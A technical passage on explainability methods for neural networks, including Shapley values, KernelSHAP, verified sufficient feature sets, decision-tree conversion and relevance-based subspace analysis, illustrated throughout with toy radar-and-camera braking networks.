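Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with a simple value function that is 1 when every feature in some set T is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy property gives features outside T a score of 0, and symmetry and completeness give features in T equal shares of 1. Every value function with v = 0 for the empty set is a weighted sum of such simple functions, so additivity determines its scores too.

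If missing sensors read 0, the both-sensors network at (1, 1) is the simple function for the pair, so each sensor scores 0.5. The either-sensor network is the radar's function plus the camera's minus the pair's, so each sensor scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average network is half the radar's function plus half the camera's, which also gives each sensor 0.5.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee derived the Shapley value formula from a different set of properties. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. They observed that LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation all explain an output as a sum of feature scores, and proposed Shapley values, under the name SHAP, as the common standard for such methods.

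### Sampling and KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ᵈ sets, which is 4 sets for two sensors and 1,048,576 for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. The usual alternative is to sample M random orders of the features, each of which takes at most d + 1 evaluations of v. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is proportional to 1/M, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

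Sampling error arises when an input's contribution depends on the order. The braking networks illustrate this, although they need no sampling. In the both-sensors network, the radar contributes 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. With 100 random orders, the estimate of its score has a standard error of 0.05, and reducing that to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders. In the average network, the radar contributes 0.5 in either order, so a single order gives the exact score.

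Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together. Like LIME, it fits a linear surrogate to outputs for random combinations of features, but it gives a combination of k features the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of such combinations. With four features, combinations of one or three features get a weight of 0.25 and combinations of two get 0.125. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, so the surrogate has to match the network exactly in those two cases. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting this surrogate to all combinations gives the exact Shapley values. In practice the software fits it to a sample, and they report that this needs fewer queries than estimating each feature's score separately.

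The number of queries also depends on the value function. If v(S) is an average over 100 recordings, evaluating 1,000 combinations takes 100,000 queries. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee offer a faster approximation, Deep SHAP, which passes scores backwards through the network as DeepLIFT does.

### Marginal and conditional value functions

In the braking examples so far, a missing sensor has read 0. Many applications have no natural value for a missing feature, so the software averages the output over values from recorded data. There are two common ways to do this:

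- The marginal value function draws the missing features from all recordings, whatever the values of the features that are present: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The conditional value function draws them only from recordings in which the present features have the same values as in the input: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The two agree if the features are independent. Suppose instead that the sensors always give the same reading, with half the recordings at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). To find the value of the radar reading alone, the marginal function fixes r at 1 and draws c from all recordings. Half of its queries then use the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. With other sensors, such a mixture may be physically impossible. For an aircraft, it could pair cruising altitude with sea-level air pressure. Training does not constrain what a network does on such inputs, so the scores may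 partly reflect arbitrary behaviour.

The conditional function avoids these inputs, but it can assign relevance to a feature that the network does not use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example equivalent to a fourth braking network, f(r, c) = r, which ignores the camera. With no readings known, the expected output is 0.5. If only the camera reading is known and it is 1, the radar must also read 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The camera contributes 0.5 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so its conditional Shapley value is 0.25, the same as the radar's. The marginal values, 0.5 for the radar and 0 for the camera, correctly show that disconnecting the camera would not change the output.

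Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal function on causal grounds. They distinguish the properties of objects in the world from the numbers fed into the network. These numbers cause the network's output, whatever the causal relations in the world. Setting some of them by hand doesn't change the others, so the correct average draws the others from their marginal distribution. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and treated marginal averages as an approximation that assumes independent features. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages were the correct quantity, and that it was a mistake to try to improve on them by estimating the conditional averages.

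Aas, Jullum and Løland, whom Sarpong and Commey cite, instead preferred conditional values for risk management. They argued that marginal values depend on inputs that never occur in the data and can give implausibly large scores to strongly correlated features. Conditional values suit someone who wants to know how informative a reading is about the prediction under normal conditions. They are harder to compute because the user has to estimate the distribution of the missing features for every combination of present ones, and errors in that estimate carry over into the scores.

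The marginal function has a clear advantage for investigating faults. The reading (1, 0) is missing from the recordings, but a muddy lens produces it. Conditional values depend only on outputs for inputs like the recorded ones. The either-sensor, average, both-sensors and radar-only networks behave identically on those inputs, so no score based on conditional values can tell them apart, however many queries it uses. Marginal values also depend on outputs for unrecorded inputs, so the engineer still has to check whether those inputs could arise in operation.

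Neither function accounts for how features affect one another in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore defines v(S) by the effect of actually setting the features in S, including the effect on other features. In a simulated salary example in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), one variable influences salary only through other variables. Its marginal Shapley value is always 0 because the salary formula does not contain it. A causal analysis can give it a nonzero value, but only if the user knows enough about the causal relationships outside the network.

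Scores based on averages also depend on how common each reading is. Suppose the radar reads 1 in half of the recordings and the camera reads 1 in 90% of them. For a network that averages the two readings, the radar's marginal Shapley value at (1, 1) is 0.25 and the camera's is 0.05, although the network weights them equally. Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar case and find the result reasonable, because an unusual reading moves the output further from its average. But the camera's low score does not mean that the camera is unnecessary.

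### Equal scores, different behaviour

The table uses the simplest case again, in which missing sensors read 0 and the input is (1, 1). It lists the scores for the radar first, then the camera.

| Network | Shapley values | Occlusion drops | Output after losing one sensor | Output after losing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-sensor | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
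| Both-sensors | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values are identical, although the networks respond differently to a muddy lens. An engineer who takes the camera's 0.5 to be the braking that the car would lose without the camera is right only about the average network. More queries would not help, because this is not a sampling error. KernelSHAP has to match the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two scores must add up to 1. The outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equal in each network, so the best fit gives each sensor 0.5, whether those outputs are 1, 0.5 or 0. The fit is poor for the either-sensor and both-sensors networks, which would warn an engineer who checked it.

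Occlusion distinguishes the networks because it directly measures the effect of losing one sensor. But it gives both sensors in the either-sensor network a score of zero, which someone could misread as showing that neither sensor matters. That network still brakes if one sensor fails, but not if both do. The same can happen in an image. If a pedestrian's head and legs are each enough for detection, covering one at a time with a small square doesn't lower the output. A larger square might cover both, but it would still miss redundant cues that are far apart.

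Safety engineers often want redundancy, but one score per sensor cannot establish it. A sensor may have a low occlusion score because the network ignores it or because another sensor can replace it. Engineers can distinguish these cases only by removing both sensors together.

### Interaction scores

An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. For the two sensors, it is

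f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0),

the same kind of difference that Xiong and colleagues used to test their measure for internal units. It is −1 for the either-sensor network, 0 for the average network and 1 for the both-sensors network. A negative score means that the sensors can substitute for each other, and a positive one that each needs the other.

The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a generalisation of Shapley values, scores sets of features as well as single features. With pairs included, the either-sensor network gets 1 for each sensor and −1 for the pair, the average network gets 0.5 for each sensor and 0 for the pair, and the both-sensors network gets 0 for each sensor and 1 for the pair. Each network's scores still add up to 1, and an engineer can now use them to work out what happens when one sensor fails.

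With three sensors, scores for pairs are no longer enough. For example, if a laser scanner is added as the third sensor, one network might output the median of the three readings and another the minimum. Both networks output 1 when all three readings are 1. If one reading drops to 0, the median stays at 1 and the car still brakes fully, but the minimum falls to 0.

When computed only up to pairs, the index gives the two networks identical scores, 0 for each sensor and 1/3 for each pair. A pair's score is its interaction averaged over random orders, and the remaining sensor is already present in one third of those orders. For the median, the interaction is 1 without that sensor and −1 with it, which averages to 1/3. For the minimum, it is 0 without the sensor and 1 with it, which also averages to 1/3. Adding a score for the triple would distinguish the networks, but the number of scores grows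 quickly as larger groups are included. Fifty image patches have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

### Fusing several methods

When different methods give different scores, averaging the scores might reduce the errors. Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2020) tested this in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*, using 45 synthetic datasets for which they knew the true importance of every feature. Each dataset had 20, 60 or 100 features, of which 20 to 100% affected the output, and one of three levels of noise. They trained four types of model on each dataset, including an eight-layer neural network.

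One study scored the features of every model with SHAP and with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. For the neural network, it also used Integrated Gradients. It then combined the scores with several fusion rules and compared the results with those from a single method averaged over the models. One of the rules, majority vote, ranks the features under each method, finds each feature's most common rank, and averages the scores from the methods that gave it that rank.

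Averaged across the noise levels, the error of majority vote was 14.2% lower than that of SHAP, the best single method. With no noise, the mean absolute error was 0.081 for majority vote and 0.098 for SHAP, with standard deviations of 0.027 and 0.022. These ranges overlap, though part of the spread comes from pooling easy and hard datasets. The advantage also depended on the share of informative features. When every feature was informative, majority vote had an error of 0.127, against 0.165 for permutation importance, but when only 20% were, its error was 0.031, higher than SHAP's 0.022. Integrated Gradients had the largest errors, but its scores came from one model and so did not benefit from averaging over four.

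The experiment is a limited guide to safety-critical systems. Rengasamy and colleagues wanted features with little correlation, because importance can be divided arbitrarily among similar features, but a car's sensors often respond to the same obstacle, so their readings are often correlated. The scores also described whole datasets rather than individual predictions. The true importances were based on how the data were generated, so a method could be counted as wrong when its scores accurately reflected a model that had learned something different.

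Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't reconcile methods that measure different things. For the either-sensor network at (1, 1), the mean of the camera's Shapley value and its occlusion drop is 0.25, which is neither the camera's share of the output nor the effect of losing the camera. Rengasamy and colleagues noted that combining methods avoids the worst single result but can also give a less accurate result than the best one. They considered it safest to investigate the cause if all the methods disagree.

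Researchers have since measured such disagreement, and Sarpong and Commey attribute much of it to assumptions that users rarely see. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions alongside the scores. They also endorse an earlier recommendation that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which value function produced them.

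## Input sets that provably fix the output

A sufficient set is a set of input features that, when held at their current values, guarantee the same decision however the other features vary within a stated range. The guarantee comes with a proof that covers every value in that range, whereas removal methods test only some replacement values for the missing features. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), a set S is sufficient for a classifier's input x if the network gives the same class to x and to every input that agrees with x on S and lies within a distance ε of x. Usually this means that each feature outside S may change by at most ε.

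The whole input is always sufficient to fix the output, but it explains nothing. A sufficient set is minimal if, after removing any one feature from it, the output would no longer be guaranteed. A minimal sufficient set is also called an abductive explanation. One input can have several minimal sets of different sizes.

Suppose that the car from the earlier examples brakes if the score is at least 0.75, and that both sensors read 1. The table lists the minimal sets for three ranges.

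| Network | Free sensors take any value from 0 to 1 | Free sensors drop by up to 0.4 | Free sensors drop by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-sensor | radar alone, or camera alone | none needed | none needed |
| Average | both | radar alone, or camera alone | none needed |
| Both-sensors | both | both | none needed |

In the first column, the radar alone is sufficient for the either-sensor network, which proves that the car still brakes when mud covers the lens, whatever the camera reads. In the other two networks, losing one sensor can lower the score to 0.5 or 0, so both readings have to stay fixed. The 0.4 range distinguishes all three networks but the 0.2 range distinguishes none, so a sufficient set means little without its range. The guarantee also applies only to this input, with the fixed sensor reading exactly 1.

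### Freeing one feature at a time

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, find a minimal set with the help of a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given range changes the decision. The procedure is:

1. Fix every feature at its current value.
2. Free one more feature, together with those already freed, and ask the verifier whether any values in the range change the decision.
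3. If the verifier proves that none do, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the feature again.
4. Continue until every feature has had a turn.

One pass is enough, because freeing more features later can only make the decision easier to change.

For the either-sensor network with the full range, freeing the radar first leaves the score at 1, so the radar stays free. Freeing the camera as well would allow both readings to drop to 0, so the camera must be fixed, and the minimal set is the camera alone. Freeing the camera first gives the radar alone. Finding redundancy requires more than one minimal set, because an engineer who sees only one of these might conclude that the network ignores the other sensor.

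The order also affects the size of the set. VeriX first frees the pixels whose removal changes the network's confidence least. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, this order gave sets of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order.

### How a verifier reaches a proof

Many verifiers start by computing a range for every unit. *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance* (Adam and Likas, 2023) gives the rules of this interval arithmetic, such as [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. When both readings in the both-sensors network, r − ReLU(r − c), are between 0.8 and 1, interval arithmetic puts the difference r − c in [−0.2, 0.2], the ReLU's output in [0, 0.2], and the score in [0.6, 1]. The lower end is below the braking threshold, although the true minimum is 0.8. The range is too wide because the calculation lets the two occurrences of r take different values.

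The range computed by interval arithmetic contains every possible output, but it can also contain impossible ones. A verifier that uses only interval arithmetic is therefore incomplete, which means it sometimes returns no answer. A complete verifier splits the problem into cases. Here, the score is c if r is greater than c, and r otherwise. The score is at least 0.8 in both cases, which proves that the car brakes. But each ReLU can double the number of cases.

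The guarantee still holds with an incomplete verifier, because VeriX keeps every undecided feature fixed, but the sets are larger. On the digits, the average set grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds.

The procedure above makes one query per feature. Answering each query is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding the smallest minimal set is even harder, because there can be exponentially many minimal sets to compare.

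### Traffic signs and taxiing aircraft

The traffic-sign experiments used 32-by-32-pixel images from the ten most common of 43 classes. VeriX's network for this task had only 20 ReLU units. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor, VeriX+. It chooses the order in which to test pixels by computing how far each pixel's permitted change could lower the class score, and it tests them in batches. One batching method needs between 11 and 2,046 checks for 1,024 pixels, depending on how many it can free, whereas testing them one at a time always takes 1,024.

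| Method | ReLU units | Permitted change per free pixel | Mean set size | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, original test | 20 | 0.5% | 357 pixels | 14 minutes |
| VeriX, rerun for comparison | 20 | 1% | 569 pixels | 32 minutes |
| VeriX+, with binary search | 20 | 1% | 356 pixels | 4 minutes |

These ranges are very small. With 256 brightness levels, a change of 0.5% is about one level. The proof in the first row therefore covers images in which 357 pixels stay the same and the others barely change, but not images with a shadow or a sticker on the sign.

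Faster methods that don't prove sufficiency often return sets that are not sufficient. Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME, estimates sufficiency by sampling. Bassan and colleagues found that only 17% of its sets for traffic signs were sufficient within the tested range. In one VeriX experiment, placing an Anchors explanation for a "keep right" sign on a different background made the network classify it as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

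Wu and colleagues used a network with 30 ReLU units that takes an image from a taxiing aircraft's wing camera, reduced to 27 by 54 pixels, and estimates the distance to the taxiway's centreline. The output is a number, so the proof has to show that it stays within a chosen tolerance. The sets included pixels along the centreline and also plain tarmac near the bottom of the image, where a line would have changed the estimate. In separate timing tests with a 3% range, the average time was about 2 minutes for a network with 20 ReLU units and 2.4 hours for a small convolutional network.

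The proof for the taxiing sets, computed for changes of 5%, does not support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that modest changes in brightness from the weather would not compromise taxiing. A change in brightness affects the whole image, including the pixels that the proof holds fixed. If a non-empty set is minimal, changing one of its pixels by up to 5%, together with the free pixels, can push the estimate outside the tolerance.

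The guarantee also doesn't show that the decision is right, since the procedure works equally well on wrong predictions. Wrong predictions did tend to need larger sets, with an average of 399 pixels for one digit classifier, compared with 177 for correct predictions. VeriX+ could also use set size to distinguish digits from traffic signs and other photographs shown to a digit classifier, but this is an easy test of out-of-distribution detection because those images look nothing like digits.

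### Larger networks

Bassan and colleagues speed up the search by merging units that behave similarly. The smaller network returns ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's outputs, so any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the original's decision does not change, the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again. On traffic signs, this cut the average time from 6.5 to 2.8 hours per image. With a time limit of 10,000 seconds, the average set had 231 pixels, compared with 502 without merging.

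*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) analyses a digit classifier with roughly 230,000 ReLU units, the largest network with a stated size in this line of work. The size alone overstates the progress, because VeriX had already processed a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU units in 2.4 hours per image using an incomplete verifier. Finding counterexamples is harder than handling large networks, and without a counterexample nobody knows whether a pixel has to be in the set. On one image, the standard procedure left so many pixels undecided that the set covered much of the picture.

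De Palma and colleagues therefore divide the features into three groups: those the verifier proved free to vary, those with a counterexample, and those it could not settle in time. Their algorithm lets the unsettled features vary while it tests the remaining ones, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same image, the pixels with counterexamples covered only a small area and suggested a recognisable change from one digit to another. The network came from research on training methods that make robustness easier to prove, so ordinary networks of that size may be harder to verify.

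In 2026, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* still reported that verification queries do not scale to state-of-the-art models, and it restricted the architecture instead. A neural additive model sums the outputs of small networks that each receive one feature. A verifier can therefore examine each network separately, and the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The braking network that computes an average has this form, but the other two do not, because in them the effect of one sensor depends on the other.

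### Sets that hold with a stated probability

A proof that a set of features determines the output has to cover every combination of values for the other features, including very unlikely ones. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) relaxes this requirement by holding the set fixed and drawing the other features at random. The set is relevant at level δ if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ.

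Suppose the radar is fixed at 1 and the camera reading is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With the threshold of 0.75, the car brakes with probability 1 in the either-sensor network, 0.5 in the average network and 0.25 in the both-sensors network. These probabilities distinguish the three networks, but they depend on the distribution of camera readings. If the camera agrees with the radar except for the 1% of the time when mud covers the lens, the radar alone is sufficient with probability 0.99 even in the both-sensors network, but the remaining 1% is the dangerous case in which the car doesn't brake because the lens is covered.

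The relaxation does not make the search easier in the worst case. Deciding whether a set of at most k features reaches level δ is complete for NP^PP, a class presumed to be much harder than NP. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set substantially closer in size to the smallest one than the full set of features is. The proofs concern Boolean circuits, but they also apply to ReLU networks, because networks of moderate size can represent these circuits. Since the results describe the worst case, they do not rule out finding small sets efficiently for particular networks.

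The framework's practical method gives each feature a score between 0 and 1 and approximates the effect of the random values by passing means and variances through the network. In tests that started with a random image and restored pixels in order of relevance, it recovered the digit classifier's original score fastest. On colour photographs, it did better than the other methods only while few pixels had been restored. Neither result provides a guarantee for an individual image.

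### Ranges instead of fixed values

Adam and Likas look for all inputs whose output lies within a chosen distance of a given output. They approximate this region with boxes, each of which gives a range for every feature. To build the approximation, one can compute the output range for a box, keep the box if the whole range is within the chosen distance, discard it if none of the range is, and split it otherwise.

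The average network is guaranteed to brake in the box where both readings are between 0.75 and 1. This is more informative than saying that both readings must stay at 1. The either-sensor network is guaranteed to brake when the radar reading is between 0.75 and 1, whatever the camera reading, so the camera is irrelevant throughout that box. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features, since halving the range of each of 20 features produces about a million boxes.

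### Converting a network into a decision tree

Splitting on the ReLUs can also produce a complete description of a network, because the network is a linear formula for any fixed set of active ReLUs. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) uses this to convert a trained network into a tree that computes exactly the same outputs. Each branch tests a weighted sum of the features, and each leaf contains a linear formula. The tree for the either-sensor network checks whether r + c is less than 1, and returns r + c if it is and 1 otherwise. The both-sensors tree checks whether r is greater than c and returns the smaller reading.

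Monke and colleagues derive relevance scores from the tree and call them ground truth because they follow directly from the network's weights. LIME, SHAP and other common methods gave different scores, and the differences grew in more complex cases. But an exact formula does not determine what relevance should mean. For example, at (1, 1), the either-sensor network's leaf contains only the constant 1, so its coefficients for both sensors are 0, as with the plain gradient. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that people can interpret importance differently, which can skew such comparisons.

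The conversion is exact only for piecewise linear activation functions, such as the ReLU. The trees can also become very large, because 20 ReLUs have up to 1,048,576 combinations of active and inactive units. Monke and colleagues report that image networks may still be too large.

### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

Sufficient sets provide a definition of relevance that can be used to check relevance scores. Huang and Marques-Silva count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. They argue that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

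A fifth braking network has a camera and a radar that each read only 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. If the radar reads 1, the network outputs 0.75 whatever the camera reads. If the radar reads 0, the network outputs the camera reading. Suppose that the brake settings 0, 0.75 and 1 each count as a separate decision. When both sensors read 1, the radar reading alone guarantees the setting 0.75 and the camera reading alone does not, so the camera is irrelevant.

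The average output is 0.625. Adding the camera reading first raises the expected output to 0.875, and then adding the radar reading lowers it to 0.75. If the radar is added first, it raises the expected output to 0.75, and adding the camera doesn't change it. The Shapley value is each input's average contribution over both orders, which is 0 for the radar and 0.125 for the camera.

Others blame the value function, since the Shapley formula only averages differences between that function's values. The calculation above measures changes in the expected output, whereas a set of features is sufficient if fixing them keeps the decision the same. If v(S) is instead the probability of the same decision when only the features in S are fixed, the radar's Shapley value is 0.5 and the camera's is 0. The disagreement also depends on what counts as a decision. If the decision is only whether the score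 reaches 0.75, the camera's reading of 1 is sufficient by itself, so the camera becomes relevant.

Changing the value function removes this conflict, but the Shapley values still do not distinguish the either-sensor network from the both-sensors network. If v(S) is 1 when S is sufficient and 0 otherwise, both sensors score 0.5 in each network with the full range and the 0.75 threshold, even though the two networks have different lists of minimal sets.

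## Linear reduction of internal activations

Linear reduction describes a layer's activations over many inputs using a few directions, whereas relevance scores and sufficient sets explain one input at a time. An engineer runs n inputs through the network and records the layer's activations in a matrix A, with one row per input and one column per unit. For the 256 activations that Kuwajima and Tanaka kept from CaffeNet, 10,000 images would give a 10,000 × 256 matrix. The reduction replaces the 256 numbers in each row with a few numbers.

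### Principal components

Principal component analysis, or PCA, chooses the directions by how much the data vary along them:

1. Subtract each column's mean, so that the data are centred on zero.
2. Find the direction along which the centred rows have the greatest variance. This is the first principal component.
3. Find the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the components found so far, and repeat.

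The directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Software usually computes them with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors the centred data matrix as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values in descending order, and each one squared and divided by n gives the variance along its component.

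Multiplying a centred row by the first k columns of V gives k coordinates, which an engineer can plot. The same columns also turn the coordinates back into a full set of activations. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) gives the formula as

A⁽ᵏ⁾ = (A − 1μᵀ)VₖVₖᵀ + 1μᵀ,

where μ holds the column means, 1 is a column of ones and Vₖ contains the first k columns of V. No other choice of k directions reproduces the centred data with a smaller total squared error.

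Users of PCA must choose k, the number of components to keep. One common rule is to keep enough components to reach a set share of the variance, such as 95%. Another is to plot the components' variances in descending order and stop where they level off. Both rules use only the activations, so they cannot show whether the network needs the discarded components. A more direct check is to rebuild the activations with several values of k and measure what changes. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* did this with 17 values from 1 to 50, comparing the similarities among the rebuilt activations with people's judgements of similarity.

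### The discarded component

The two sensor readings of the braking networks can stand in for a layer with two activations. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 recordings:

- 495 of an empty road, at (0, 0)
- 495 of a plain obstacle, at (1, 1)
- 5 with a muddy lens, at (1, 0)
- 5 with a dead radar, at (0, 1)

Both readings have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and their correlation is 0.98. The first component is the direction (1, 1), which tracks the sum of the readings and accounts for (1 + 0.98)/2 = 99% of the variance. The second is (1, −1), which tracks their difference and accounts for the remaining 1%. A 95% variance threshold would keep only the first component.

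Projecting a pair of readings onto the first component replaces both with their average, so the muddy lens example moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). A proxy model is the original network running on activations reduced in this way.

| Network | Output at (1, 0) | Proxy's output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Either-sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both-sensors | 0 | 0.5 |

The either-sensor and average networks depend only on r + c, so their proxies are exact for every input. The both-sensors network computes min(r, c) = (r + c)/2 − |r − c|/2. Removing the difference term leaves (r + c)/2, which is what the average network computes. The proxy for the both-sensors network is therefore right on 990 of the 1,000 recordings and wrong on the ten in which a sensor has failed. An engineer who studied the proxy would expect the car to brake at half strength when a sensor fails, but the car would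 not brake at all.

Even for the same network, the result also depends on which inputs the engineer collected. Without the ten faults, the correlation would be 1 and the second component would have no variance. With 50 recordings of each fault and 450 of each normal case, the correlation would fall to 0.8 and the first component would hold 90% of the variance, so the 95% threshold would keep both components.

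Decomposing the weights can avoid this dependence. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies SVD to the weights of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, without collecting any inputs. In the both-sensors network, the ReLU's weights are 1 and −1, so their only singular vector is the difference direction that PCA discarded. But weights do not show how often real inputs vary along a direction.

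In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2022) used reduced activations to detect unusual inputs. They reduced each of three hidden layers in two image classifiers to three features and divided each feature's range into 5 or 10 intervals. From these intervals, they built a Bayesian network, a set of tables listing the probability of each interval given the previous layer's features. Images altered to fool the classifier often had noticeably different probabilities from ordinary test images, although one type of attack sometimes escaped detection. PCA did about as well as two other reduction methods, and the choice of intervals made more difference than the choice of method.

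They also scored each feature's importance by shifting it to a neighbouring interval and measuring the change in probability. These scores describe the Bayesian network, and Alshareef and colleagues acknowledge that the network does not relate the features to the classifier's decisions. Alshareef (2023), in *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, extended the network to predict class labels and found it a decent approximation of the original classifier. Any detector of this kind will miss a change confined to the discarded directions, because such a change leaves every monitored feature unchanged.

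### Non-negative factorisation

A principal component can have both positive and negative entries, so a single coordinate may mix the presence of one thing with the absence of another. Non-negative matrix factorisation avoids this by approximating A with a product WH in which neither matrix has negative entries. Each row of H is a pattern of activations, and each row of W gives the amount of each pattern in an input. The patterns are only ever added, so they cannot cancel each other. The method suits layers that end in a ReLU because their activations are never negative.

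To extract visual concepts from a convolutional layer, an engineer treats every position in every image as a separate row. CaffeNet's last convolutional layer has 13 by 13 positions, so each image contributes 169 rows of 256 activations. Rearranging a column of W into the 13 by 13 grid gives a map of where its pattern occurs in the image. A person then looks at the regions with the highest values and names the pattern, for example "wheel".

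For the 1,000 recordings, factorisation with two patterns gives the radar (1, 0) and the camera (0, 1), which are easier to interpret than PCA's sum and difference. With one pattern, the result is (1, 1), and the muddy lens again becomes (0.5, 0.5). The user still has to choose the number of patterns, and for most data different starting values can lead to different factorisations. Chormai and colleagues cite a comparison in which non-negative factorisation gave concepts of higher fidelity than clustering.

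### Choosing directions by relevance

Neither PCA nor non-negative factorisation takes into account how the network uses the activations. Principal relevant component analysis, or PRCA, by Chormai and colleagues, does. As described earlier, several attribution methods score an internal unit by multiplying its activation by a measure of the network's response to it. Let a be the vector of activations and c the vector of responses, so that the layer's total relevance is aᵀc. If the columns of U are d directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, the relevance of the subspace they span is

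R = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc).

PRCA chooses U to make the average of R over a set of inputs as large as possible. That average equals the trace of Uᵀ E[acᵀ] U, which depends only on the symmetric part of E[acᵀ]. The best directions are therefore the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues of

E[acᵀ + caᵀ].

If c is replaced by a, this matrix becomes 2E[aaᵀ] and the method reduces to PCA without centring.

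For example, a layer might have two independent activations, one ranging from −10 to 10 with mean zero and the other from 0 to 1. If the output equals the second activation, then c = (0, 1). PCA ranks the first activation highest because it varies far more. The PRCA matrix has a single nonzero entry, twice the mean of the second activation, so PRCA picks that activation, the only one that affects the output.

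But PRCA still fails in the muddy lens example. With gradient times input as the attribution method for the both-sensors network, and a slope of 0.5 for a ReLU at zero, the sum direction has a relevance of 0.5 at (1, 0) and the difference direction has −0.5. Their averages over the 1,000 recordings are 0.5 and −0.005, so PRCA also keeps the sum and drops the difference. PRCA favours directions that provide evidence for an output, and disagreement between the sensors can only lower this network's braking score. An engineer investigating a failure to brake should also examine the directions with the most negative eigenvalues.

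Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on image classifiers, using 10,000 activation vectors per class. They reduced a layer to one direction, computed a heatmap from that direction's relevance alone, and removed image patches from most to least relevant. A lower score means the class output fell faster. The table gives the results for three classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Directions kept | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
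|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant single channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PCA component | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA component | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| All | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Largest error bar | ±0.30 | ±0.10 | ±0.42 |

PRCA scored best among the one-dimensional reductions in all six combinations of classifier and attribution method that Chormai and colleagues tried. Its lead over PCA is large for VGG16 and NFNet-F0, where PCA did worse than a random direction, but well within the error bar for ResNet18. On VGG16, one PRCA component even did better than the full layer. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the full layer includes signals against the class, which hide mildly relevant features in the heatmap. Dropping those signals improves this score, but in the braking example they are the reason the car doesn't brake.

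In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) present a later version that targets the margin between the predicted class and the runner-up. It adds two stabilising terms, one for the size of the activations and one for the size of the responses. The researchers used the resulting directions to train small models to imitate a large one on a few chosen classes, and report better accuracy than existing methods that match the two models layer by layer.

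### Several subspaces and a watermark

A network's decision may depend on several factors. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) extends PRCA by dividing the whole activation space into K subspaces at right angles to one another. It computes each subspace's relevance for each input and sets negative values to 0. It then averages over the inputs in a way that emphasises high values, which favours subspaces that are highly relevant for some inputs. A second average, over the subspaces, emphasises low values, so that the relevance is not all in one subspace. No closed formula gives the best division, so the software starts with a random division and improves it step by step, restoring the right angles after each step.

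A backward pass through each subspace gives a separate heatmap. For VGG16's "basketball" class, four subspaces corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. In a version of the patch test that removes patches for all four heatmaps in parallel, DRSA scored 2.81 on VGG16, compared with 3.20 for the same procedure without the network's responses. On NFNet-F0, both scored 1.96.

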